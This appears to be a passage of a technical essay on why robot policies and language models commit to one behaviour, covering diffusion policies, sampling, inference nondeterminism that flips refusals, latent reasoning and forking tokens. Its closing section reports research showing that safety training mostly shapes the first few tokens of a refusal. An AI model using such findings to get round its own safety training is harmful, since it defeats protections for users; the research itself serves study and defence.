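At s = 0, the energy has two equally deep valleys, at a = −1 and a = +1, with a hill of height 1 between them. At s = 0.01 the left valley is about 0.02 deeper, so the robot goes left, and at s = −0.01 the right valley is deeper by the same amount, so it goes right. When s changes from 0.01 to −0.01, the energy of any action from −1 to +1 changes by at most 0.02, but the chosen action changes by about 2.

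Florence and colleagues proved that this works for any policy whose graph is closed, which for the obstacle means that both −1 and +1 count as correct at s = 0. Their energy is the distance from the point (s, a) to the nearest point on the graph of correct actions. It is zero for correct actions and positive for all others, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 however abruptly the policy jumps.

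A second theorem covers networks that only approximate this energy. For any distance ε > 0, a good enough approximation ensures that the observation and chosen action together form a point within ε of the graph. With ε = 0.01, the robot might pass on the side that would be right if the obstacle were a centimetre from its actual position. It can't choose the middle, which is a distance of 1 from the graph. As in greedy decoding, the discontinuity is in the final selection, so the network doesn't need to be steep.

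Florence and colleagues trained implicit policies to give each demonstrated action lower energy than sampled alternatives. They tested jumps in isolation with a simulated particle that had to fly to one goal and then switch to another. With 2,000 demonstrations, the implicit policies succeeded 95% of the time in up to 16 dimensions, while explicit policies trained on squared error reached that rate only in up to 8.

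They also ran 60 trials per method on each of four tasks with a real robot arm. The last two tasks gave partial credit.

| Task | Implicit policy | Explicit policy |
|---|---|---|
| Push a red block, then a green one, to assigned targets | 85% | 35% |
| Push both blocks to either target in either order | 88% | 55% |
| Insert a block with a tolerance of 1 mm | 83% | 7% |
| Sort eight blocks by colour | 48% | 20% |

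The gap was largest for the insertion, where the robot had to nudge the block just far enough. Florence and colleagues describe this behaviour as highly discontinuous. But jumps probably don't explain the whole gap. In another test, networks had to find the coordinates of a dot in an image, a task with neither jumps nor conflicts. With few training images, the implicit network's errors were still 10 to 100 times smaller.

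Energy functions proved hard to train. In *Conditional Energy-Based Models for Implicit Policies*, Ta, Cousineau and colleagues (2022) found that the 2021 method used an incorrect formula for the random noise in its search, but that the correct formula often worked less well. They could not fully explain why.

### Starting from noise

Diffusion policies start with random numbers in place of an action and remove the noise step by step. In Chi and colleagues' version, each step computes

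Aₖ₋₁ = α(Aₖ − γ ε(o, Aₖ, k) + η),

where ε is the network's estimate of the noise in the current action Aₖ, η is a small amount of fresh noise, and α and γ set the size of the step. The starting noise largely determines which of several good actions the process ends at.

The policy does not produce an average, even though the network that estimates the noise also learns by squared error. Jia, An and colleagues (2026) explain why in *MARS Policy* for flow matching, a closely related method. Squared error averages the directions in which the network moves an action, but different random starts still lead to different results.

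We can work this out for the obstacle with evenly split demonstrations. During training, a point moves in a straight line from a random start a₀, drawn from a standard normal distribution, to a demonstrated action a₁:

a = (1 − τ)a₀ + τa₁, with τ running from 0 to 1.

Many of these lines pass through the same point at the same time, and squared error teaches the network their average velocity:

v(a, τ) = (tanh(aτ/(1 − τ)²) − a)/(1 − τ).

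The tanh term is the average destination of the lines through a. At first it is zero, so every point drifts towards the middle. Later it approaches +1 for positive a and −1 for negative a, so the points separate. Points that start above zero end at +1, and those that start below zero end at −1. A point that starts at exactly zero stays there, and the robot hits the obstacle.

A real network is also continuous in the starting noise, so a narrow range of starts still leads to a crash. If the final action has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000 with respect to the start, this range is at least 0.002 wide, and about one random start in 1,250 falls within it. The transition band is now in the noise instead of the obstacle's position, so no position makes the robot crash every time.

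Chi and colleagues reported that their diffusion policy improved on earlier methods by an average of 46.9% across 15 tasks. In the Push-T task, it went left in some runs and right in others, without switching sides during a run. A mixture policy and an implicit policy both favoured one side. Chi and colleagues considered the ability to represent several good actions (multimodality) one of the main advantages of diffusion.

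### Is multimodality the reason for the success?

*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) questions this explanation. It compares flow matching with ordinary regression, which outputs the action directly, on 28 benchmarks. Earlier comparisons had often given generative policies, such as diffusion and flow, better network architectures than regression policies. When both methods used the same architectures, flow matching was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that require high precision.

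They then looked for separate modes at states where these seemed most likely. In Push-T, they placed the robot on the block's axis of symmetry, and every path they sampled from the flow policy went to the same side, whereas Chi and colleagues' diffusion policy used both. According to *PRISM* (2026), the demonstrations themselves split between left and right pushes near the centre of the block but mostly agree near its corners.

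Pan and colleagues also replaced the flow policy's random action with the average of 64 samples. Success rates fell only from 97% to 95% in Push-T, from 99% to 97% in a kitchen task, and from 80% to 76% in Tool-Hang, a precise assembly task. Starting from zero noise every time worked about as well as starting from random noise. By contrast, averaging the actions of a policy that passes an obstacle on either side would cause a crash.

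In a third test, Pan and colleagues removed conflicts from the data by using a deterministic policy as the demonstrator. Flow matching still beat regression, by 72% to 64%, compared with 78% to 58% on the human demonstrations. The gap shrank from 20 points to 8, so conflicting or inconsistent human actions may have caused much of it. They accept that some hidden multimodality may remain and claim only that it can't explain the whole difference.

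They attribute the missing modes to sparse data. A grid with two points along each of 20 dimensions has about a million points, so demonstrations almost never pass through the same state twice. If one person goes left in one state and another goes right in a slightly different state, their disagreement appears in the data as a jump between nearby states, which the network can fit with a steep switch.

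Regression can represent such jumps at least as well as flow matching. Pan and colleagues estimated how much each policy's actions changed in response to small changes in the robot's state. The average Lipschitz constants were 0.90 for regression and 0.45 for flow matching in Push-T, and 14.07 and 12.43 in the kitchen task. These are averages over 100 states, so they may not show how steep a policy is inside a narrow transition band.

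To find out what did help on the precise tasks, the team built a policy that runs the network only twice. The first run predicts an action, which is multiplied by 0.9 and fed back in for the second run to correct. During training, the second run also receives demonstrated actions with noise added. At run time, the policy uses no randomness, so it can't produce different actions in the same state, yet it performed about as well as flow matching. On the hardest of four task sets from the LIBERO benchmark, it succeeded 82.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for flow matching and 78.0% for regression with squared error.

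Pan and colleagues think that repeated correction keeps actions plausible in unfamiliar states, but they don't know why it does so better than regression.

These results apply to popular benchmarks, but researchers can build tasks where conflicts matter. Jia and colleagues trained policies on 200 demonstrations of a navigation task with four routes past the obstacles. A deterministic policy often got stuck near an obstacle, while a flow-matching policy used all four routes. On some other tasks with two good options, the deterministic policy learned fastest in some training runs and failed completely in others.

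*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether a diffusion policy learns all the valid actions depends on its training data. In the paper's artificial task, every observation has four separate ranges of valid actions. When the policy was trained on 1,000 observations with one recorded action each, it memorised those actions and did not use the other three ranges. When it was trained on ten observations with 100 actions each, it used all four ranges evenly. With 100,000 examples, one action per observation was enough, because the policy could learn from similar observations.

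More variety doesn't necessarily make a robot more successful in a single attempt. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes a training method that restores options lost by ordinary diffusion policies. On two real tasks, the new policy used each hand equally often, but its success rate fell from 75% to 60% when putting fruit on a plate and from 100% to 90% when putting a can in a bin. Variety is more useful when software can generate many actions and choose the best. In a simulated truck-unloading task, Chew Chia and colleagues found that recording several actions per state substantially improved this kind of search.

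### Loss and output stage

Whether a policy blends two behaviours depends on both its training loss and its output stage. Continuity alone can't explain the robot's crash when demonstrations conflict. In a lookup table with a separate entry for every state, neighbouring entries can differ by any amount, but squared error still sets an entry to 0 if its demonstrations are evenly split. A mixture density network is continuous in all its outputs and can still avoid the obstacle, because the software samples one of the curves. Continuity forces a blend only when the network outputs the action itself and the correct action changes abruptly as the state changes.

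Jia and colleagues isolated the effect of the loss in an experiment. Over 100 runs of the navigation task, their flow policy went through the four passages 20, 24, 29 and 24 times. When they added a loss term that penalises the distance between the final action and the demonstrated one, the counts changed to 10, 36, 40 and 4, so the policy mostly used the two middle passages.

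## What changes when a language model picks one token at a time?

If half the demonstrations for a prompt open with "Sorry" and half with "Basic", a language model learns to give each word a probability of 50%, and the software randomly picks one. A regression network would output the average of the two words' vectors, which does not correspond to any word.

Write a reply to the prompt x as the tokens y₁, …, yₙ. Its probability is

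p(y | x) = Πₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. Each of these probabilities comes from a softmax and is continuous in the prompt's embedding vectors, so the product is too. A small enough change to those vectors therefore changes the probability of any given reply only slightly. The reply itself can't change continuously, because the software outputs either one text or another.

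The software draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and opens with "Sorry" if u is below p(x) and "Basic" otherwise. Suppose p is the logistic curve with k = 10 and its midpoint at x = 0.5. If u is 0.3, the opening switches from "Basic" to "Sorry" at x = 0.415, and if u is 0.7, it switches at x = 0.585. For any fixed u the switch is sharp, but its location is random because u is random. The gradual curve appears only when we average over many draws.

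### Why a reply stays on one side

A robot that chooses again at every step which side of an obstacle to pass zigzags into it. A language model also samples again for every token, so we might expect its replies to alternate between apology and instruction.

Suppose the model knows two scripts of 20 tokens, a refusal and an answer, which differ at every position. If the software drew each token independently, with a 50% chance for each script, the probability of getting all 20 from the same script would be

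2 × (1/2)²⁰ ≈ 0.0000019,

or about two in a million. A typical reply would take about ten tokens from each script and make no sense.

Each draw depends on the earlier ones, because the software appends each token to the text before the network computes the next distribution. Suppose the first token of a 20-token reply is a 50/50 draw between two scripts, and the network then gives 99% probability at each step to the script the reply has started. Then 0.99¹⁹, or 83%, of replies follow one script to the end. The other 17% contain at least one stray token, so a constant 99% is not quite enough to keep every reply on one script.

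In real text, the evidence for one script builds up. If each token already written adds 4.6 to the log-odds of continuing its script, the second token continues the first token's script with probability 99%, the third with 99.99% and the fourth with 99.9999%. About 99% of replies are then coherent, and nearly all the others switch scripts at the second token.

In all three versions, half the replies have the refusal's token at any given position. Feeding each token back into the model changes only which tokens appear together in the same reply. A 50% probability of refusing therefore produces some whole refusals and some whole answers.

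How the start of a response affects the rest depends on what the model has learned. Few texts in its training data apologise for not being able to help and then give full instructions, so training tends to make that continuation unlikely. A good partial answer normally has to be a third kind of response with its own probability, because switching randomly between refusal and compliance would not produce one. The choice between these responses can also come after the first token, as the next section discusses.

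### Temperature and ties

When a model chooses between two tokens, the log-odds are the logit gap divided by the temperature T. A gap of 1 therefore gives the leading token a probability of 73% at T = 1, 97% at T = 0.3 and 99.995% at T = 0.1. If the log-odds rise with slope k as an input varies at T = 1, the slope at other temperatures is k/T. With k = 10, the probability rises from 1% to 99% over an input range of 0.92 at T = 1, but only 0.28 at T = 0.3.

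A token's probability varies continuously with the logits at every temperature T above zero. In greedy decoding, the limit as T goes to zero, the probability jumps where the two highest logits are tied. Software needs a rule for exact ties, such as taking the token listed first, but no rule removes the jump.

Lowering the temperature can also move the midpoint of the switch. Suppose a model can begin a refusal with "Sorry", "I" or "Unfortunately", each with probability 20%, and an answer with "Basic", with probability 40%. If the first token determines whether the model refuses or answers, it refuses 60% of the time at T = 1 but only 23% of the time at T = 0.3. At T = 0 (greedy decoding) it always answers, because "Basic" is the most probable single token. The reply at T = 0 therefore doesn't always show the behaviour that is most likely at T = 1.

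A model does not always give the same reply to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recorded some flips between refusal and compliance at that setting. It attributes them partly to errors by the automated judge and suggests that rounding in the graphics processors also contributes.

### Eighty texts from one prompt

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, shows how much rounding alone can change a model's output. The company gave Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

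All 1,000 texts had the same first 102 tokens, which ended in the middle of a sentence about where Feynman was born. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Since the most common text appeared only 78 times, the 992 must have split repeatedly later.

The texts differ because rounding errors depend on the order of addition. In Thinking Machines' account, the software splits its sums differently for different batch sizes, so the order depends on how many requests the server is processing together, which users can't control. When the company replaced three operations (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) with versions that add in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version of this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26.

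Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives two runs on the same prompt many more chances to diverge. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B produced diverging texts on more than 90% of a set of 500 maths problems in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in float32.

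One of their examples is a near-tie. In one run "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in another "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap between the two logits differed by about 0.125 between the runs, twice the smallest change that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw in bfloat16.

Even a low rate of token changes makes most long texts diverge. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty cite earlier work in which batching changed 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens. If each token has an independent 0.3% chance of changing, 26% of texts diverge within 100 tokens and 95% within 1,000.

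The final answers can diverge too. The DeepSeek model's accuracy on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 maths competition did not vary across the 12 set-ups in float32, but in bfloat16 it had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or just under three problems. On the larger set, the standard deviation was only 1 point. The length of the replies to a given AIME problem varied by about 9,000 tokens on average, compared with about 200 for the non-reasoning Qwen2.5-7B. But Yuan and colleagues allowed the reasoning models 16 times as many tokens, so the comparison exaggerates how much less stable they are.

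The two teams disagree on why the order of addition changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute the change to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines quotes that explanation and rejects it, because the operations in a normal forward pass don't depend on which thread finishes first. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time. Yuan and colleagues deliberately changed the batch size and hardware in their experiments, so their results don't contradict this.

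Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found further evidence for Thinking Machines' account. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 changed exactly the same number of tokens, which suggests that the software added numbers in the same order for all three. With texts of 512 tokens, batching changed nothing at any batch size they tried. Random noise would not produce these patterns. A tester who used only 512-token texts would wrongly conclude that the model is deterministic.

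### Rounding errors and refusals

"Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct, so the 80 texts do not show that rounding changes whether a model refuses or complies. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this on three small models at temperature 0. When the batch conditions changed, an automated scorer changed its label on 0.51% of the safety prompts and 0.14% of ordinary questions. Kadadekar checked 63 of the changed cases by hand and found that only 17 were real changes of behaviour. The rest were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. The corrected rate is about 0.16%.

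He then reran 55 cases that the scorer had flagged. The label flipped in 22 of them with standard software and in none with software that gives the same result for any batch size. This is good evidence that the batch size caused those flips, although a single person judged the 63 cases and the models had at most three billion parameters. In an extension to 15 models, safety prompts were no more fragile than ordinary questions, and 159 flips went from compliance to refusal while 81 went the other way.

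Rounding often changes the wording of a reply but seldom changes whether the model refuses. We would expect this if most near-ties are between tokens that lead to the same kind of reply. Rounding can flip the behaviour only when one of the nearly tied tokens leads to refusal and the other to compliance.

Besides using finer arithmetic, developers can train a model to avoid near-ties. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty added the penalty

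λ · max(0, m − g)

to the training loss, where g is the gap between the top two logits, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the margin m is twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured rounding error. On school maths problems, the share of replies that differed between running alone and running in a batch of 32 fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

An earlier version of the penalty compared the correct token with its strongest rival, which made the problem worse. Where the model preferred a wrong token, training raised the correct one until the two were nearly tied. Even the better version only makes near-ties rarer. The remaining flips happened at the same logit gaps as before, with a median of 0.125.

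### Reasoning with averaged tokens

The software could also skip the choice and feed the network an average. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, do this while a model reasons. Instead of the embedding of one token, the next input is the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

ẽ = Σₖ pₖ e(k).

If "Sorry" and "Basic" each have a probability of 50%, the vector ẽ lies halfway between their vectors. The software returns to ordinary sampling for the final answer, so the user still gets normal text.

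Zhang and colleagues present this as an approximation to considering every possible token t at once:

Σₜ p(t | x) p(y | x, t) ≈ p(y | x, ẽ).

The left side is a mixture, where we run the network once for each possible token and average the resulting probabilities. The right side is a blend, where we run the network once on the average token. The two sides would be equal if the network responded linearly to its input, but networks are not linear. The robot passes safely whether it goes left or right, so the average result is a safe pass, but it crashes if it takes the average of the two actions.

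Zhang and colleagues report that the reasoning model QwQ-32B averaged 86.3% accuracy on four maths and science benchmarks with averaged tokens, up from 83.8% with ordinary sampling, and that its reasoning was shorter. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, used the same software on eight benchmarks and found that QwQ-32B scored lower with averaged tokens (80.1%) than with sampling (82.4%). Two other models of the same size also did worse with averaged tokens.

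Wu and colleagues tested how the network handles an averaged token by running the same step with three different inputs: the average, the most probable token alone, and the second most probable token alone. Over nearly a million steps, the prediction from the average was usually almost identical to the prediction from the most probable token, and often about as different as possible from the prediction from the second.

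Most of these averages were lopsided. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, measured how evenly QwQ-32B spread the weights in its averaged tokens. The mean entropy was 0.18, close to that of a 95%–5% split between two tokens, compared with 0.69 for an even split. We can learn little about how the network would treat a real blend from a vector that is 95% "Sorry".

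Wu and colleagues therefore also built more balanced averages by hand. They picked steps at which two tokens would lead to very different continuations and averaged the two with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. They then translated each layer's activations into likely next tokens and found traces of both continuations in the first two or three layers. In later layers, the first token's continuation took over and the second's faded, so the network mostly settled on one continuation even though the software had not picked a single token.

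Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trace this tendency to pretraining. They fed Pythia-1B equal mixtures of random tokens and measured the entropy of its predictions at each layer. Entropy dropped sharply in the last layers of the trained model but stayed high in a copy with random weights. The drop developed gradually across training checkpoints. But low entropy shows only that the model became confident about some next token. That token could in principle reflect both parts of the mixture, so the comparison by Wu and colleagues is more direct evidence.

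A blend of two tokens can sometimes produce an answer that neither token produces alone. When Marro and colleagues asked Llama 3 for the colour of something halfway between apples and bananas, it answered green, which it gave for neither fruit. But apples and bananas play the same part in a sentence. Refusing and complying are more like the tokens Wu and colleagues chose, which lead the text in different directions.

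If the network mostly follows the top token, averaging amounts to greedy decoding, and the reasoning Wu and colleagues obtained did resemble greedy reasoning. They restored randomness by adding Gumbel noise to the log-probabilities. Taking the largest of the resulting values would sample exactly from the original softmax, but they applied a softmax to them, which gives an average weighted towards a randomly chosen token. This raised accuracy to between 0.4 and 1.1 percentage points above ordinary sampling for the three models. Another form of noise brought accuracy roughly level with sampling, so most of the recovery came from the randomness rather than the averaging.

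### Reasoning without words

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) leave out the token probabilities. Their method, Coconut, feeds the vector from the network's last layer back in as the next input. They claim that such a vector can hold several possible next steps at once, so the model can search them in parallel.

After a set number K of these latent steps, the model writes its answer in the usual way. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives the probability of the answer y as

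p(y | x, e₁, …, e_K) = Πₘ p(yₘ | x, e₁, …, e_K, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁),

where the e's are the latent vectors. Coconut therefore delays the discrete step without removing it. The latent steps are continuous functions of the prompt, so the probability of refusing still has to pass through 50% on any path between a refused prompt and an answered one. The switch could become steeper, though. If every latent step doubled the distance between two nearly identical prompts, ten steps would multiply it by about 1,000, much as in the model of Buridan's ass.

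In an ordinary chain of thought, the software makes a discrete choice at every reasoning token. A model that refuses a prompt half the time may be almost certain to refuse after one piece of reasoning and almost certain to comply after another. With latent steps, the software makes no random choice before the answer begins, so uncertainty about whether the model will refuse can last until then.

Whether it lasts depends on how developers train the model. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used Coconut to fine-tune four pretrained models on logic puzzles about invented categories, in which the model must follow a chain of statements such as "every dax is a wug" to one of two answers. Removing the latent steps lowered accuracy by at most 1 percentage point. The final answer was already the leading candidate before the latent steps began, so the models were taking a shortcut instead of weighing alternatives.

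Small models that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch did use the latent steps. Without them, a two-layer model's accuracy on a simplified version of the puzzles fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. At the intermediate steps, its vectors gave the most weight to the correct next category but also gave considerable weight to the other possible next categories. This blending inside the network also required wide vectors. Among models with about 15 million parameters, a wide two-layer model scored 96% with the latent steps and 31% without, while a narrow 12-layer model scored 72% with them and 70% without.

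Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, looked at questions on which a model really was divided. They used Coconut and a related method, CODI, kept only yes-or-no questions that a model answered both ways in repeated samples, and measured at each latent step t

S(t) = min(p_yes(t), p_no(t)).

S is 0.5 when both answers are equally likely and close to 0 when one dominates. Its value depended on the method used to read the probabilities. Scoring the two answers in a fixed template gave a low S from the first step, so the output already clearly favoured one answer. With the latent vector read through a separate prompt, S stayed much higher until it dropped at the last step.

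The second reading suggests that the vectors keep some support for the losing answer until late. A prompt that reads the vectors badly would also make both answers look about equally likely, but it would less easily explain the drop at the end. The finding does not necessarily conflict with the shortcuts reported by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, whose fine-tuned models were almost always right and had little uncertainty between answers. In both studies, the models still gave a single written answer.

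### Filling in several tokens at once

Visible blends do appear in diffusion language models. These start from a row of masked positions, predict all the missing tokens at once, fix some of them and repeat. If the software fixes m tokens in one step, it draws them from

q(y | x) = Πᵢ p(yᵢ | x).

This formula does not condition on earlier tokens, unlike the one at the start of this section. Tokens drawn within the same step are independent, as in the version of the two-script example whose output almost never made sense.

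*Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a prompt whose answer is either "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars", followed by two masked positions. The model produces "Harry Potter" when it fills the positions one at a time, but "Harry Wars" is the most likely result when it fills them in parallel. *Dependency-Aware Revocable Decoding for Efficient Diffusion Large Language Model Inference* (2026) describes such errors as common and gives "Los Diego" as another example.

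If "Harry Potter" and "Star Wars" are equally likely and the model estimates every token correctly but samples each position independently, all four combinations have a 25% chance, so half the results are nonsense. Small errors can make a nonsensical combination the most likely. If the model gives "Harry" 55% in the first position and "Wars" 55% in the second, "Harry Wars" gets about 30%, each real title about 25% and "Star Potter" about 20%. Choosing the most probable token in each position then produces "Harry Wars" every time.

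A better network would not solve this. *ParallelBench* (2025) gives a lower bound on the error of any model that fills in all positions in a single step, and the bound rises with how strongly the tokens depend on one another. For two equally likely scripts of n tokens that differ at every position, the bound is n − 1 bits. With 20 tokens that is 19 bits, or a factor of 2¹⁹ (about 524,000), the inverse of which is the earlier figure of two in a million.

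Practical systems therefore avoid fixing uncertain tokens together. According to *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the models Dream and LLaDA choose which tokens to fix by the confidence of each prediction, and LLaDA masks some of the least confident ones again. *A Survey on Parallel Text Generation* (2025) describes a stricter rule in the Fast-dLLM system, which fixes all tokens above a confidence threshold, or only the most confident one if none reaches it. With a threshold of 90%, neither position in the film example qualifies, so Fast-dLLM fixes only "Harry" and then takes it into account when predicting "Potter".

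The same rule should keep a model from mixing refusal with compliance. When the model could either refuse or answer, the opening words of both responses have middling probabilities, so the software fixes one word and the model adjusts the rest to fit it. The risk of mixing is greatest when the threshold is low or when a developer saves time by fixing a set number of tokens per step.

Averaged tokens also help in parallel decoding. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* feeds a weighted average of candidate tokens back into positions that are still undecided, which shifts probability from "Harry Wars" to "Harry Potter". The prediction at each position can then depend on the likely tokens at the others before any of them is final.

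The benefit of parallel decoding depends on the text. *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?* (2026) found that common training texts depend strongly on their order, and that steps in written-out maths reasoning become easier to predict from earlier steps as the chain goes on. The paper argues that diffusion models learn this order from the data, so they tend to generate text from left to right even when their design allows any order.

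## At what point in an answer does the model settle on refusing or complying?

If a model refuses a prompt half the time, each reply still ends in either refusal or compliance, so the outcome must become settled somewhere in the text. To find where, researchers cut a finished reply at successive points and have the model continue it many times from each cut. The model has settled once the continuations consistently refuse or consistently comply.

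Let pₜ be the probability of a refusal when the model continues from the first t tokens of a reply. For the lock question, p₀ might be 0.5. The probability might still be 0.5 after the word "I", because "I can" and "I can't" are both possible. After "I can't" it might be 0.98, so the second word is where that reply settles on refusing.

The value of pₜ is the average of pₜ₊₁ over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. A token can therefore raise the refusal probability only if another token would have lowered it. If every finished reply is either a refusal or compliance, it follows that

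p₀(1 − p₀) = E[(p₁ − p₀)²] + E[(p₂ − p₁)²] + …,

where E is the average over sampled replies. The left side is a fixed budget of uncertainty, which is 0.25 when p₀ = 0.5. A single token can use it all with a jump of 0.5, or 25 tokens can share it with typical steps of 0.1. When p₀ = 0.99, the budget is only about 0.01, so large jumps must be rare.

Resampling gives only an estimate of pₜ. With ten continuations per cut, the standard error at pₜ = 0.5 is 0.16, so a tester would notice one large jump but not a series of small steps.

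### Forking tokens

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed this method for single tokens. They looked for forking tokens, meaning tokens whose replacement with a likely alternative leads to a very different outcome. GPT-3.5 first wrote one reply to each question with greedy decoding. At every position, they took up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5%, generated 30 continuations from each, and had a second model extract the final answers. This took about a million tokens per reply, so they used only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

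The study used two statistical tests. Change-point detection tracks how far the distribution of final answers has moved from its starting point and checks whether a curve with sudden breaks fits that movement better than a straight line. Survival analysis estimates the chance that a sampled reply reaches its end without any token shifting the distribution by more than a set distance. With two possible answers, that distance corresponds to a shift of about 42 percentage points.

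| Task | Replies with a sudden change | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a coin through several flips | 0% | 20% |
| Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 30% |
| Algebra problems, multiple choice | 30% | 33% |
| School maths problems | 27% | 18% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 43% | 13% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% | 26% |
| Write a story with one of two endings | 7% | 27% |

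Survival is low even where sudden changes are rare, because the small risk at each token adds up over a long reply, as it does with rounding errors. A fork that the greedy reply did not take also does not appear in that reply's curve, so the coin task can have no sudden changes and still have a survival rate of 20%.

Some forks were easy to understand. In one question about an actress, the correct answer was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where GPT-3.5 named the wrong person, and almost every continuation after that gave the wrong answer. Other forks were surprising. In a maths problem, the most likely result depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

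Bigelow and colleagues may have counted too many forks, because they weighted each sampled continuation by its probability even though sampling already favours probable texts. The probabilities of long texts vary enormously, so a few of the 30 continuations can dominate the average and make it jump by chance. None of the seven tasks involved refusals.

### Critical windows

*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) gives a general theory of such jumps. It treats the possible replies to a prompt as a mixture of sub-populations. As a reply gets longer, fewer of these remain compatible with it. A critical window is the stretch of text over which the compatible sub-populations narrow from a larger group to a smaller one.

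Suppose the replies to the lock question are refusals, partial answers and full instructions, and we cut a partial answer after its first sentence. That sentence could open a partial answer or full instructions, but not a refusal. If the model continues from there many times, we should get partial answers and full instructions in their usual ratio, and almost no refusals.

The theorem makes this precise with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For some small ε, the cut must meet two conditions:

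- The openings of partial answers are within ε of the openings of all answers, partial or full.
- The openings of all answers are at least 1 − ε² away from the openings of refusals.

The distribution of the continued texts then differs from that of all answers by at most

ε(1 + max(1, W)/√2),

where W is the ratio of refusals to answers among all replies. If half of all replies are refusals and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.085, so no kind of text is more than 8.5 percentage points more or less common than expected.

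The proof adds two errors. The first comes from starting with the opening of a partial answer instead of a typical answer. It is at most ε, because continuing two sets of texts by the same rule cannot make them easier to tell apart. The second comes from continuations that turn into refusals, and it gives the term with W. These continuations are rare because the opening almost never occurs in a refusal.

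The theorem does not guarantee that the window is narrow, or that any cut meets both conditions. Li and colleagues therefore calculate the width for specific cases. In one, a model solves a problem by a series of steps that each go forwards or backwards. A strong solver goes forwards with probability 0.5 + Δ and a weak one with probability 0.5 − Δ. The window in which the text reveals a strong solver closes after about

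ln(2/ε²) / (2Δ²)

steps. With ε = 0.01, this is 55 steps for Δ = 0.3 and 495 steps for Δ = 0.1. The theory thus allows for gradual decisions as well as sudden ones. If one token separates refusals from answers, the window is one token wide, but if each sentence gives only a weak hint, it can cover most of the text.

In a simple test, Llama-3.1-8B filled in five blanks, such as whether someone adopted a dog or a cat. The chance of reproducing the original choices jumped exactly where each choice appeared in the text, as the theory predicts. This confirms the calculation in a case where the position of each decision was obvious in advance.

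The team then tested three models on seven maths and reasoning benchmarks, with 400 questions per benchmark and 100 continuations per cut. They counted a critical window whenever the chance of reaching the original answer rose by more than 50 percentage points between neighbouring cuts. On a set of competition maths problems, this happened in 42% of replies from Llama-3.1-8B, 30% from Phi-3 and 17% from Qwen-2.5-7B. Replies with a critical window were less accurate on every benchmark, by 3 to 73 percentage points.

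Hard questions could produce both the windows and the errors, without one causing the other. The chance of an answer can rise by more than 50 percentage points only if it was below 50% before, so a window can appear only where the model was undecided. Models are more often undecided on hard questions, which they also get wrong more often.

### The first few tokens of a refusal

Models that answer without reasoning first usually settle on refusing or complying at the start of the answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) took the text of harmful replies and compared how models predicted each token before and after safety training. The predictions differed far more at the first few tokens than later.

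A small change at the start of a reply is often enough to determine whether the model refuses or complies, since a reply tends to continue as it began. Starting Llama-2-7B's replies with the opening words of a refusal cut the share of harmful replies from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the words, even though the model had no safety training. Safety training can therefore succeed in ordinary tests by making those words likely, even if it barely changes the rest of the model's behaviour.

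Qi and colleagues attribute this to how the model is trained. People who write demonstrations do not start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it cannot learn from the reward how to recover from one.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason, based on the training loss. The loss for a demonstrated token with probability p is −ln p, and its slope with respect to the token's log-odds is −(1 − p). Training therefore pushes hard on unlikely tokens and barely at all on tokens that are already likely. In a 20-token refusal, the first token might have a probability of 1% and each later one 99%, given the text before it. Measured by the size of the slope, the push is 0.99 on the first token and 0.19 on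 the other 19 combined, so the first token receives 84% of the total.

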